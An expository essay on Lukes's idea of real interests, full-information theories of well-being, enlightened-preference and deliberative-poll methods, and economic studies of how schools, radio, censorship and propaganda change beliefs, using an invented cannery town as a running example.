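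If night work is making Marta ill, she has an interest in doing less of it, even if she is proud of it. A researcher can check her health without asking what she thinks of unions, so this standard is useful when people have adjusted their wants to what seems possible. But by this standard, she has an interest in a union only if it is a good way to limit night work. People can decline an opportunity, so Marta can have an interest in being free to join a union without having an interest in joining one.

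Someone also has to write the list. Sen has declined to endorse a fixed one and prefers to leave its contents to public discussion. Even people who agree on a list may disagree about how much sleep to give up for more pay, which is much of what the packers are voting on.

### What a fully informed person would want

Some philosophers keep a person's desires as the standard but try to remove the effects of ignorance and bad reasoning. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, traces this theory from the claim that whatever a person desires is good for her. But she may desire a strong drug without knowing its long-term effects, so a second version counts only what she would desire if she knew about the drug and its consequences. She also needs to know about the alternatives, and perhaps to experience what they are like. A third version therefore counts what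 she would desire if she had full information about every life open to her, understood it, had experienced all those lives and chose sensible means to her ends.

Richard Brandt had proposed a procedure for finding such desires in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). In what he called cognitive psychotherapy, a person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right times. Brandt counts the desires that survive this as rational. Marta would picture the sleepless weeks, the dues and the empty plant. If her dislike of unions faded, Brandt would call it irrational. The procedure poses a difficulty for students of power, because a dislike the newspaper had instilled deeply enough might survive and would then count as rational.

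Another difficulty is that a fully informed person may want things that are of no use to the person she used to be. Shemmer gives the example of an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and wants to work on a complicated problem. Peter Railton therefore treats the informed self as an adviser. In his 1986 definition, a person's good is "what he would want himself to want, or to pursue" if he considered his present situation with full and vivid knowledge and without errors of reasoning. An informed Marta who had discovered a talent for negotiation might want to lead the union, but she might still advise the actual Marta, who hates meetings, to vote for the union and stay off its committee.

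David Velleman objected to Brandt in 1988 that there is no single way to represent a fact vividly. A film about a strike, a table of wages and a song about a picket line might all be accurate, but what Marta wants might depend on which one she encountered.

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that this approach is unworkable. The informed self has to compare possible lives, but no description can fully convey some experiences, so she might live the lives one after another. By the tenth she would remember the previous nine, so she could not learn what it is like to be a packer who has known only the cannery. Or she might forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. She would then have several judgements, each made from a different outlook, and no obvious way to combine them.

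Connie Rosati raised a similar problem in 1995. As Shemmer summarises it, a fully informed person would have to occupy conflicting points of view at the same time, and he thinks this defeats the theory in its usual form. Rosati also argued that Marta might not care what her informed self wants, because she might not see that person as really her. Rosati was unsure how much this proves. The informed self might still have some authority if she addressed the concerns that made Marta want better information.

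Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, replies that Sobel's argument requires a judge who never makes mistakes. If the informed self can sometimes be wrong, she can manage with incomplete knowledge. The post also describes a 2006 master's thesis by Stephen Campbell, who suggested comparing lives in pairs and accepting a rough ranking, as people do with flavours of ice cream. One reader commented that he could already tell that a day with a good book was better than a day of beatings from angry baboons. Another answered that one easy comparison does not show that every comparison is possible.

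This is true, but a researcher studying power rarely needs every comparison. The packers are choosing between two futures in one town, and workers elsewhere have lived in something like both. Sobel's and Rosati's objections are strong against full information as a definition of well-being, but they don't count against the weaker claim that Marta would choose better if she knew the illness figures and the union's rules. Political scientists who use statistics to estimate what informed citizens would prefer need only something like that.

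Shemmer identifies another problem, which is that an adviser who knows everything may still be unkind. If an informed self wants leisure for herself and hard work for her less informed counterpart, this may only show that she enjoys seeing the counterpart suffer. Sobel suggested that an ideal self might find ordinary life so pitiful that she would wish her actual self dead. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent would make the theory circular, because benevolence means wanting to promote someone's well-being, which is what the theory was supposed to define.

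David Enoch asked in 2005 why anyone who thinks that desires make things good would want to improve the desires first. People change the battery in a watch because the watch might show the wrong time. If the watch's reading determined the time, they would have no reason to change it. A reasonable answer is that many desires depend on beliefs about how to get something else. Marta wants a quiet life and thinks that voting no will give her one, so better information would help her get what she already wants. This justifies correcting her beliefs about unions, but not replacing her wish for a quiet life.

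### An answer that depends on the question

By 2005 Lukes had stopped looking for a single standard and wrote that what counts as a real interest depends on the purpose, framework and methods of an explanation, which the researcher has to justify. For example, a researcher who wants to know why workers accept low wages might use their material interests, while basic capabilities would be more useful for explaining why some wives put up with beatings. Lukes saw no reason to expect a definitive list of interests that would settle moral conflicts or prove an explanation true.

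This reply saves much of the theory. It fits Lukes's later view that people have several conflicting interests, and it lets researchers study power before philosophers agree about well-being. Objections to full-information accounts also threaten the theory less, because those accounts are only one of several possible standards.

But Lukes no longer hopes that real interests could settle whether the cannery dominates its workers. One researcher might look at Marta's sleep and conclude that it does, while another might compare her wages with the risk of closure and conclude that it does not. If both can justify their standards, Lukes has no further test to decide between them. A researcher might also choose whichever purpose gives the answer they prefer, which is close to what Polsby feared.

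Researchers can reduce this risk by naming their standard before they collect evidence and by checking whether their conclusion holds under other standards. Suppose the cannery hides figures showing that night work makes packers ill. Connolly's test, basic needs and full information all support calling this harmful. These standards are less likely to lead to the same conclusion about a cannery that makes its workers proud of night work.

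### Dupes and the power to mislead

The British political scientist Colin Hay thought Lukes should not have built a moral judgement into the concept of power. In 1997 he complained that the theory condescendingly treats ordinary people as dupes who cannot see their own interests, while academics supposedly can. He preferred to define power without referring to interests, as the ability to shape other people's conduct or the circumstances in which they act. Researchers could then criticise particular uses of power separately.

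But Lukes had argued in 1974 that any view of power depends on some moral or political conception of interests. Even a definition that leaves interests out involves a value judgement, because someone has to decide which of A's many effects on B are significant. Hay's separation is still useful in practice, because two researchers who disagree about what is good for Marta can agree that the cannery's newspaper changed her vote.

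Lukes answers the charge of condescension by reinterpreting false consciousness. He accepts that the phrase has bad historical associations and can sound patronising, but he uses it to refer to the power to mislead and does not claim that intellectuals have access to truths other people cannot see. People can exercise this power by censoring information, spreading disinformation, encouraging bad reasoning, making changeable arrangements seem natural, or obscuring where people's beliefs and desires come from. Its victims need not be stupid, since plenty of educated people have trusted their savings to a fraudulent fund manager.

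This interpretation also gives researchers something they can check. Suppose the newspaper reported that a strike had closed a cannery up the coast, when the building had burned down. A researcher could show that the report was false, that Marta believed it and that it affected her vote, without first deciding what a good life for her would be. The researcher would still need a standard of interests to show that the report had harmed her.

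This interpretation is harder to apply to the way people bring up children. A girl who learns to admire people who work through the night may not have learned anything false, but her admiration may still benefit the cannery. Lukes could say that someone has misled her if she does not know where her admiration came from. But most people, including those who support unions, cannot trace the sources of their values. Ignorance of a value's origin is therefore weak evidence that someone has used power against a person's interests.

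### The danger of paternalism

In 1958, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin gave the best-known warning about the idea of real interests. He argued that rulers who believe they know what people's "real" selves want can ignore what those people say, and may even coerce them in the name of the people's own freedom.

Lukes considered a version of this danger in 1974, when he asked whether A can exercise power over B in B's real interests. One answer is that A can, but only until B recognises those interests, when the power relation ends. That answer could give a tyrant an excuse. Another is that B has a real interest in autonomy, so A never serves B's real interests by overriding B's objections. Lukes called this second answer an anarchist defence against tyranny and noted that it implies most influence is power. He was attracted to it but adopted the first. To limit the danger, he relied on evidence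 and on his rule that B, not A, identifies B's interests.

This safeguard is weakest before B has had a chance to choose. If Marta has never chosen independently of the cannery, someone else has to predict what she would want, and that person may be a union organiser with a stake in the answer. The organiser can also dismiss any refusal by saying Marta is not free enough yet. Colonial governments made a similar argument when they said the people they ruled were not ready to govern themselves.

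The safeguard works better if both sides agree on the conditions in advance and accept the result. The organiser and the owners might agree to a secret ballot, a guarantee against dismissals and equal time to speak. If Marta still votes no, that is evidence against the claim that she would want a union if the cannery weren't pressuring her. An organiser who calls for another condition after every defeat is no longer letting Marta identify her own interests.

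Even a correct judgement about Marta's interests does not entitle anyone to act on it against her will. On Lukes's own account, the judgement gives a reason to intervene, but other reasons can outweigh it, and her right to decide for herself may be one of them. The friends of the bride in Sobel's example can tell her that the marriage will fail, but they should not use force to stop the wedding.

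Shemmer proposes a further limit on advice from a fully informed self, which would also suit human advisers. The person advised must in principle be able to accept the advice reasonably, which requires that someone she has good reason to trust could see its justification. He imagines an informed self who converts to a religion, which the evidence permits but does not require, and who then wants the actual self to convert too. The actual self may reasonably refuse. An organiser could meet Shemmer's condition by showing the illness figures to Marta or to a nurse she trusts, but not if all he can do is promise that Marta will be grateful after joining.

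## Estimating what informed citizens would prefer

As a practical substitute for the fully informed self, political scientists estimate what the public would want if everyone were well informed. They base the estimate on how the preferences of people who know a lot about politics differ from those of similar people who know little, and they call the result an enlightened preference.

Althaus (2003), in *The Impact of Information Effects*, presents estimating informed preferences as a way past the dispute over false consciousness. He groups Lukes's 1974 book with theories that treat interests as objective, which is a little unfair because Lukes leaves it to people to identify their own. Althaus quotes the political theorist Jane Mansbridge, whose definition of interests adds perfect information to Connolly's test of living out each choice. Surveys can't give people that hindsight, so researchers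 settle for the knowledge that some citizens already have.

### From a quiz to a prediction

The researcher starts with a survey that tests people's political knowledge and asks which policies they favour. The blog post *Extending the Enlightened Preference Approach* gives typical knowledge questions, such as how many senators each state has. The researcher also records income, sex, race, party and so on, and turns each person's test result into a score, k, between 0 and 1.

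Next comes a statistical model. With a single social characteristic, x, it looks like this:

Probability that person i supports the policy = F(a + b·xᵢ + c·kᵢ + d·xᵢ·kᵢ)

F is a curve that keeps the answer between 0 and 1, and the researcher chooses the values of a, b, c and d that best fit the survey. The term with d allows knowledge to affect different groups differently, so the researcher need not assume that well-informed landlords and well-informed tenants want the same things. The researcher then sets everyone's k to 1, leaves x alone, and averages the new probabilities over all N people:

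Enlightened support = (1/N) · Σ F(a + b·xᵢ + c + d·xᵢ)

Suppose the port's residents are asked whether the town should limit night shifts. Let x be 1 for people in cannery households and 0 for everyone else, with the invented values a = 0.40, b = −0.20, c = 0.10 and d = 0.40. To keep the arithmetic simple, F returns the sum unchanged.

| Invented figures | Share of town | Average score | Support now | Predicted support at a score of 1 |
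|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannery households | 60% | 0.4 | 40% | 70% |
| Other households | 40% | 0.6 | 46% | 50% |
| Whole town | 100% | 0.48 | 42% | 62% |

Nearly all of the rise comes from the cannery households, which know less now and whose opinions vary more with their knowledge. The rise turns a minority into a majority, although nobody in the port has changed their mind.

### Votes, policies and particular facts

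In *Uninformed votes* (1996), Larry Bartels applied the method to the six American presidential elections from 1972 to 1992, using national post-election surveys. In place of a quiz, he used interviewers' ratings of how much each respondent seemed to know about politics. He estimated each voter's chance of choosing a given candidate, then the chance for a fully informed voter with the same social characteristics. The two estimates differed by about ten percentage points on average. Incumbent presidents did almost five points better than they would have with a fully informed electorate, and Democrats almost two points better.

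In *The Irrational Electorate*, an essay for general readers, Bartels describes actual votes as about halfway between fully informed votes and coin flips. He puts the average effect on an election result at three points, which can decide a close election. Individual deviations therefore cancelled out largely but not completely, because many voters were wrong in the same direction. The estimate assumes that the same people vote however informed they are. When researchers let turnout vary too, extra knowledge mainly leads more people to vote and strengthens their existing leanings, and the few changed votes largely average out.

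Althaus studied opinions on policies rather than candidates, using questions from the 1988 and 1992 election surveys. Simulated informed opinion was generally more liberal than actual opinion on social questions, for example, but less favourable to a large federal government. He attributed the gap partly to how little the public knows on average and partly to differences in knowledge between groups. The second cause matters for the study of power. If poorer people know less about politics, an ordinary poll may be a worse guide to their informed preferences than to those of richer people.

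But general knowledge may be the wrong thing to measure. In 2001 the political scientist Martin Gilens found that ignorance of facts about particular policies, such as whether crime was rising or how much of the federal budget went on foreign aid, affected people's opinions in ways that tests of general knowledge did not capture. In experiments, he gave a random half of respondents the relevant fact before asking their opinion. This changed opinions, most of all among people who already knew a lot about politics. A packer who can name every senator may therefore still want something different after seeing the cannery's illness figures, and a researcher who only set her general knowledge score to 1 would miss that change.

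### Informing real people

James Fishkin devised a more direct approach, the deliberative poll. Researchers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefings, bring them together to discuss the issues and question experts, and then survey them again. *Considered Opinions*, by Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell, describes the first such poll, at which 301 British people met in Manchester in April 1994 to discuss crime.

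A much larger American experiment took place in Dallas in September 2019. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, report that 526 registered voters spent a long weekend discussing 47 policy proposals. Participants received briefings vetted by experts with opposing views and met in moderated groups of about 13. They did not vote by show of hands, and they gave their final opinions in confidential questionnaires. A control group of 844 people from the same national panel answered essentially the same questions at about the same times, without the briefings or discussions.

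Republicans and Democrats started far apart on 26 of the proposals and moved closer together on 22 of them. Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%. Democrats, who mostly opposed the idea already, became more opposed. Republican support for DACA, a program protecting people whose parents brought them to the country illegally as children, rose from 36% to 61%. The control group hardly moved, so events in the news can't explain these shifts. Deliberation did not always bring the parties together, though. Republicans liked the Green New Deal, a plan for heavy public investment in renewable energy, slightly less on Sunday than before they arrived.

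The control group cannot show which part of the weekend changed people's minds. Fishkin and colleagues say that earlier polls that tested the parts separately found little or no change among people who received only the information. Discussion also had an effect beyond that of the briefing in an Irish pilot assembly. These findings are awkward for the statistical method, which is used to predict what people would want if nothing but their knowledge changed. Gilens did change opinions with single facts, but those facts were surprising and directly relevant to the question, whereas a balanced briefing on refugees gives readers on both sides something to agree with.

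Discussion can also distort opinions. Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions?*, examined whether discussion in deliberative polls makes participants' views more alike, more extreme or closer to those of the socially advantaged. They found no strong or regular tendency towards any of these. That is reassuring about polls with trained moderators, but a meeting the cannery organised might go differently.

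The new opinions did not all last. Bradburn and his co-authors found that the Dallas participants still differed from the control group about a year later in how they intended to vote and how they voted. But PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022), a teaching page about the experiment, asks students why participants eventually went back to their old views. One possible answer is that the new opinions depended on the unusual conditions of the weekend. Another is that people went home to the newspapers, friends and employers that had helped form their old opinions, in which case the change back is some evidence of outside influence.

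### Chatbots as informants, mediators and stand-ins

Bringing 500 people together for a weekend of deliberation is expensive, while a chatbot can talk to millions. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) tested whether conversations with AI move opinions in the same direction as deliberation does. They randomly assigned 4,088 Americans to one of six language models, all from 2025, and to one of twelve topics from earlier deliberative polls. Three-quarters discussed their topic with the model, and the rest talked to it about travel. Unlike most experiments on AI and political opinion, this one did not instruct the models to persuade.

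After conversations averaging ten minutes, about 44% of those who had discussed policy said the model had changed their views. Across the 65 proposals, average opinion tended to shift in the same direction as it had in the deliberative polls. The group that discussed travel showed no such pattern, so discussing policy seems to have mattered. The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale in the original polls but did not shrink in the AI conversations. One plausible reason is that people in the polls could meet and like someone who held the opposing view, whereas a chatbot can only present the arguments for it.

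The six models had very similar effects. They may have supplied the same relevant facts, or they may share a slant from similar training text. Agreement with deliberative polls does not show which explanation is right if the polls' briefings had the same slant. Hewitt and colleagues warn that similar outcomes do not imply similar mechanisms, and they advise against training models to match the benchmark.

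AI can also run part of the discussion. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a model that drafts a statement for a group to endorse, based on the members' written opinions, and revises it after they criticise it. Participants preferred its drafts to those of human mediators more often than not, and groups were less divided afterwards. But people can agree on a statement without being well informed, and whoever drafts it influences which disagreements come up.

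A cheaper proposal is to leave out the citizens and ask a model to predict how their views would change, but the evidence so far is discouraging. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) tested five leading models by having them answer as Republicans or Democrats before and after reading balanced arguments. None changed as human deliberators do, and the failures were concentrated on questions that touched partisan identity. GPT-5.1's simulated partisans became more hostile to the other party, whereas real ones become less so. A model that imitates a group's current views may therefore still predict its informed opinion poorly, because informed opinion depends on how people respond to new arguments.

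*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) makes a closer comparison, using South Korea's 2017 deliberative poll on whether to finish two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The researchers built AI agents from real respondents' first answers, put them through the same survey and deliberation, and compared each stage with the real panel. They also separated the effect of the agents' discussion from changes that only looked like deliberation. This was sensible, because a simulation can reach the right percentage for the wrong reasons. A model may even reproduce the result from its training data, since the real figure, about 60% in favour of finishing the reactors, has been public since 2017.

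### Who already knows, and who chose the facts

People who know a lot about politics also differ from other people in other ways. They may be more curious, more trusting of officials or less tired in the evenings. Researchers can adjust for income and education, but not for traits they never measured. In the port example, suppose that half of the apparent effect of knowledge in cannery households comes from working day shifts, which leaves people free to read and also makes them less dependent on night pay. Informing everyone would then raise support to 55% rather than 70% in those households, and to a narrow majority of 53% rather than 62% in the whole town.

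In *Knowledge and collective preferences*, Sturgis (2003) applied the statistical method and deliberative polling to the same respondents and got broadly similar results. Under both methods, knowledge strongly affected individual opinions, many of these effects cancelled out across the public, and substantial collective shifts remained on a significant minority of issues. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, and it is stronger evidence than a second statistical study would be because the two methods have different weaknesses.

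People who score high on tests of political knowledge can also be wrong about the facts that matter. Bartels notes that in 1988 most strong Democrats said inflation had got worse under Ronald Reagan, although it had fallen from 13.5% to 4.1%. Such mistakes are often most common among high scorers, apparently because people who follow politics closely also absorb what their party's leaders would like to be true. Setting everyone's score to the maximum may therefore simulate more exposure to party leaders as well as more knowledge of the facts.

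The choice of facts needs defending even when all of them are true. A briefing on night work that covered wages and export orders would lead people to different preferences from one that covered sleep and heart disease. Deliberative pollsters deal with this by having a committee of people with opposing views vet the materials, which works if the people who are losing out are represented on it.

The problem is worse when the suspected power supplies the information. If the researcher in the port bases the quiz on what the cannery's newspaper prints, the highest scorers will be its most faithful readers. They may like night shifts more than anyone, and the researcher would then present the cannery's opinion as the town's enlightened preference. The same problem affects the half of the topics in *DeliberationBench* that concern how chatbots should behave. There, chatbots informed people about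 rules for chatbots, and the comparison came from a forum commissioned by Meta, which made one of the six models. The answers may still be sound, but they cannot establish that people consent to these companies' influence. To establish that, a researcher would want critics of the companies to write some of the material, and would check whether opinions depend on who wrote it.

Better information also leaves some shaped wants unchanged. If every child in the port learned to admire people who work through the night, high and low scorers will share that admiration, so comparing them will not reveal it. A researcher would have to compare the port with another town, as Crenson did with Gary.

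### What the average says about Marta

The invented model gives Marta, as a member of a cannery household, a 70% chance of supporting a limit on night shifts if she were fully informed. This means only that about seven in ten people who resemble her on the measured characteristics would support one, and she may be among the other three. Adding her age, her wages and her father's lost savings to the model would narrow the group, but at some point nobody in the survey would both resemble her and have a top score, so the model would have to extrapolate from people less like her.

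Averages can also mislead in the other direction. In the elections Bartels studied, individual votes deviated from informed ones by much more than the results did, so a town's vote could match its informed vote even if many residents voted against their informed preferences. A gap between the actual and informed totals is evidence that ignorance is affecting the outcome, and it is a good reason to show the packers the illness figures before they vote, but it doesn't show how Marta would have voted if she had been informed.

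## How far states have changed beliefs through schools, broadcasting and censorship

Governments that run schools and radio stations control much of what people learn. When a government changes a textbook or takes over a broadcaster, researchers can compare similar people who received different messages. Economists have used several such changes to measure how far a state can move people's beliefs.

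### A common scale

The studies measure different things, from votes to trust in judges, so economists often convert the results into a persuasion rate. This is the share of people who adopt a view or an action because of a message, among those who received it and would not have adopted it anyway. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, a survey of the evidence, use this formula:

f = (yT − yC)/(eT − eC) × 1/(1 − y0)

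T is the group the message is aimed at and C is a comparison group. In each group, y is the share that holds the view and e is the share that received the message. y0 is the share that would hold the view without any message.

The formula comes from a model in which a share y0 of the targeted group would agree without the message. The message reaches a share eT of the rest and convinces a share f of those it reaches, so yT = y0 + eT·f·(1 − y0). For the comparison group, yC = y0 + eC·f·(1 − y0). Subtracting the second equation from the first and rearranging gives f.

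A high persuasion rate can go with a very small change in public opinion. Suppose a campaign mails out reminders to vote, which reach 10% of the targeted group and nobody in the comparison group. Turnout is 81% in the targeted group and 80% in the comparison group. The persuasion rate is 0.01/0.10 × 1/0.20, or 50%. Half of the recipients who would otherwise have stayed at home went out to vote, but those recipients were so few that turnout rose by only one point.

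The formula for persuasion rates assumes that a message never drives anyone away. If a speech wins over ten listeners in a hundred and repels four, the researcher sees a net gain of six. *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-in-Differences* (Jun and Lee 2024) shows that a rate calculated from the net gain is then a lower limit on the share of people persuaded. But *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (Jun and Lee 2023) found that the measure economists commonly use often overstates the true rate. It is safest to treat persuasion rates as rough estimates.

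### What schools have changed

Between 2004 and 2010, the Chinese government introduced new high school textbooks, a few provinces at a time. It wanted the politics textbook in particular to shape students' beliefs, and officials wrote of forming "a correct worldview". Students could have an entirely different politics textbook from those who had entered high school a year earlier.

*Curriculum and Ideology* (Cantoni, Chen and colleagues, 2017) surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University who had entered high school between 2006 and 2009. The study compared students from the same province who had used different textbooks, then subtracted the difference between the same year groups in provinces where the textbooks had not changed. This method, difference in differences, removes lasting differences between provinces and any nationwide drift in opinion.

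Students who had used the new book trusted officials more and thought bribery was less common. They saw China as more democratic and were more sceptical of free markets and of unconstrained democracy. The government wanted all of these changes. They were modest, at around 10–20% of a standard deviation (a measure of how much students' answers vary). Trust in banks, foreign investors and people in general did not change, so the book had not simply made students more trusting.

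The median persuasion rate across the questions was 8%, and more than a quarter of the questions had rates above 20%. Cantoni and colleagues consider this large compared with the effects of media, and these rates from their paper and DellaVigna and Gentzkow's survey give some idea of the range:

| Message | What people did or said | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cards mailed to voters in New Haven | Voted | 1% |
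| Serbian radio heard in Croatia | Voted for nationalists | 4–5% |
| Fox News on American cable television | Voted Republican | 3–8% |
| Independent Russian television | Voted for the opposition parties it supported | 8% |
| New Chinese politics textbook | Expressed the intended attitudes | 8% (median) |
| Door-to-door canvassing in New Haven | Voted | 16% |

The Chinese figure is the only one in the table that measures attitudes, which people can change more easily than their behaviour. It also depends on the researchers' choice of cutoff. For questions with several possible answers, they counted a student as holding the intended view if the answer was at or above the median, so a student could count as persuaded after moving from 3 to 4 on a five-point scale of trust.

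The new politics textbook may have persuaded students partly by teaching them facts. The word "election" appeared 120 times in it, up from twice in the old one, and students who used it were more likely to know that China holds elections for village heads. Learning about a real election is a good reason to think a country somewhat more democratic, though the government chose which facts to include.

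The study's main weakness is its sample. Only 18.6% of the students invited to the online survey completed it. The researchers later gave a paper version to 347 students who had not responded, and the estimated effects went in the same direction on eight of twelve measures. Peking University students are also unusually good at learning textbooks, which may make the effects larger than elsewhere, and unusually liberal, which may make them smaller. Some students may have answered insincerely, although the ratings of officials covered the whole scale. Jun and Lee's reanalysis with newer methods produced slightly larger persuasion rates and confirmed the main findings.

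The Chinese students had left school no more than about four years before the survey. Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, looked for effects after half a century. They used national surveys from 1996 and 2006 that asked Germans seven questions about Jews. They counted people as committed antisemites if they gave one of the two most hostile answers on a seven-point scale to each of three questions. These asked whether Jews have too much influence, are partly to blame for their own persecution and exploit their status as victims.

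Germans born in the 1930s were 5.8 percentage points more likely to be committed antisemites than other Germans, whose rate was 3.6%. If everyone born in the 1930s received the Nazi message, and 3.6% would have become committed antisemites without it, the persuasion rate is about 6%. That is close to the rate for Fox News, but it counts only people who still held extreme views in late middle age or older. Germans born in the 1930s were also more hostile to Jews on average across all seven questions, by 0.35 points on the seven-point scale.

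This comparison is weaker than the Chinese one because nobody of the same age in Germany had escaped Nazi schooling. People born in the 1930s also lived through bombing, defeat and hunger as children, which may have affected their views of other groups. When Voigtländer and Voth compared them only with other Germans born before 1950, the gap fell to 3.9 points. Another difficulty is that men born in the 1920s spent more of their youth under Nazism, yet extremists were not unusually common among them. Voigtländer and Voth suggest that many of the most fanatical had died in the war, often as volunteers in the Waffen-SS. In support of this, they found that fewer men of that age had survived in towns with more antisemitic activity before and during the war.

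Until 1990, East Germans lived under Communism and West Germans did not, so researchers can compare people of the same age from each side. In *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs Schuendeln (2005) found that after reunification East Germans favoured redistribution and state intervention more than West Germans did, even after allowing for their economic incentives. The difference was largest among older people, who had lived under Communism for longer. East Germans' views were moving towards those of West Germans, and the study predicted that the difference would disappear in one to two generations.

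That forecast now looks optimistic. Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln (2023), in *Good Bye Lenin Revisited*, found that a gap between East and West Germans remained 27 years after reunification and was closing more slowly than before. Even young East Germans were more favourable to a strong state than West Germans, apparently because they had learned this view from older generations. Parents can therefore pass on an opinion after the government that encouraged it has disappeared.

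But it is unclear how much of the gap comes from indoctrination. NBER's *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences*, a summary of the 2005 study, mentions both teaching the virtues of Communism in schools and getting used to a large public sector. A woman who relied on a state nursery for years may support state nurseries because hers was useful. Millions of people also left East Germany before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and those who stayed may have been more comfortable with its government. Schools and employers had shaped West Germans too, so the study measures the difference between two upbringings. It cannot show what either group would have wanted if nobody had influenced them.

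### Radio, and listeners who turned against it

Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany*, studied what happened when control of German broadcasting changed hands. In the last years of the Weimar Republic, the government introduced political news that favoured it, and Nazi support grew more slowly in areas with access to radio. After Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, radio carried pro-Nazi broadcasts before the last competitive election on 5 March. In a draft, the same economists (listed as Zhuravskaya, Enikolopov and colleagues) treat the geographical differences in access as close to random. They report that within one month, Nazi control of radio wiped out the negative effect that radio had previously had on the Nazi vote.

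When voters change direction in a month, the broadcasts have probably affected what they think of the parties, or which party they expect to win, rather than their values. Adena and colleagues found that once the dictatorship was established, radio helped the Nazis enrol new party members and incited ordinary citizens to attack Jews or denounce them to the authorities. Some of those people may have believed what they heard, while others may already have hated their neighbours and learned from the radio that they could now act on it safely.

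The broadcasts were most effective where antisemitism had long been common, and they had the opposite effect where it had been rare. The average for the whole country therefore combines people the broadcasts won over with people they repelled, while the persuasion rate assumes they repelled no one.

Voigtländer and Voth found that the number of radio subscribers or cinema seats in a town did not predict how much more antisemitic its Nazi-era children became. They infer that schools and youth organisations mattered more, which is plausible, but they could not test this directly because these were much the same everywhere. Their findings and those of Adena and colleagues can both be right. Adena and colleagues studied what people did in the 1930s, while Voigtländer and Voth studied what people who had been young then believed 60 or 70 years later. Radio could have affected behaviour at the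 time without having a lasting effect on beliefs.

### Why uncensored news changed little by itself

Rulers can also shape beliefs by blocking information. If censorship works only because people can't reach the truth, giving them access should undo its effects. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested this between 2015 and 2017 with about 1,800 university students in Beijing. They gave a randomly chosen majority 18 months of free access to tools for bypassing China's internet filter and recorded which foreign websites these students visited. For four months, they also encouraged some of the group to visit blocked Western news outlets.

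Students who received only the tools did not seek out politically sensitive information. Those who also received encouragement did, and they kept reading it after the encouragement stopped. This reading changed their knowledge, beliefs and plans. According to the American Economic Association's summary, they became more pessimistic about the economy, more sceptical of the government and more likely to plan on leaving China. Lantern, which makes software for evading censorship, reports that access and encouragement together moved the median student from the 47th to the 56th percentile across the outcomes measured.

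The paper's subtitle refers to two novels, George Orwell's *1984*, where the state hides the truth, and Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, where people have no wish to find it. Chen and Yang's evidence suggests that China partly resembles both. The filter hid information that changed students' minds when they read it, but most students did not want that information until someone drew their attention to it. Yang concluded that "we have to carefully think about the demand for information too". Students who learned something new passed little of it on, and Chen and Yang calculate that the censorship system could survive even if many more citizens gained access to the uncensored internet.

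This is some of the best evidence for Lukes's claim that power can affect what people want. Someone who has never read a blocked newspaper has little reason to think it worth the trouble, so censorship may reduce demand for what it blocks. A few months of encouragement had a lasting effect on the students, so their lack of interest was not a settled preference.

A more ordinary explanation is that students in most countries read little foreign news. A researcher could find out how much of the indifference was due to censorship only by offering similar encouragement to students in a country without it. The encouragement was also an influence, because the researchers chose which outlets to promote. The experiment therefore shows what Beijing students thought after reading Western journalism, and they might have reached different conclusions if they had chosen their own reading from everything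 available.

### Propaganda that fails to convince

In *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda*, Huang argues that clumsy slogans can help a government even when they fail to persuade, because they can deter protest. In a survey experiment, he showed people crude messages from a Chinese propaganda campaign running at the time. The messages could worsen people's opinion of the government, but also made them less willing to protest.

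Huang explains this by treating propaganda as a signal of power. A weak government would struggle to put the same slogan in every office and make people sit through it. Even a citizen who finds the slogan ridiculous can infer from seeing it everywhere that the state is strong and resistance is dangerous. US Steel's reputation had a similar effect in Gary, where it was enough to keep people from raising a complaint. In Lukes's terms, this kind of propaganda is closer to coercion than to the third dimension of power, because it leaves people's grievances intact and makes them afraid to act. Huang warns that it can also damage a government in the long run, since people who obey out of fear may stop when the state looks weaker.

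Huang and Cruz (2022), in *Propaganda, Presumed Influence, and Collective Protest*, found evidence that propaganda can control dissent more effectively by changing how people see their fellow citizens than by persuading them directly. Someone who thinks a broadcast is nonsense but assumes the neighbours believe it will not expect them to join a protest, and so may not protest either. Lukes's definition does not clearly cover this case, because the broadcast secures compliance by changing a belief, but the person still wants a different government and the conflict over interests remains.

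The Chinese government has tried to make its propaganda more enjoyable. Zhang and Liu (2025), in *The Paradox of Soft Propaganda*, describe a shift towards films, music, video clips and games with political messages. They leave open whether this persuades people. Entertainment may reach more people than slogans do, but they may enjoy it and ignore the politics.

### Age, monopoly and prior belief

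The German and Chinese school studies are consistent with the common assumption that indoctrination works best on the young, but neither compared children with adults who had received the same lessons. In East Germany the effect was largest among older people, so the length of exposure may matter at least as much as the age when it starts.

A monopoly on information helps a state change beliefs, but it does not have to be complete. The Peking University students could use the internet, including some foreign sources, and the new textbook still changed their views. Its effect was not significantly different for those who consumed foreign media. Chen and Yang's experiment suggests why a partial monopoly may be enough, since most students did not seek out blocked news even when they could read it for free. But the state has to maintain the monopoly to keep favorable opinions of the government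 secure, as the students in the experiment who did read foreign news became more critical within a few months.

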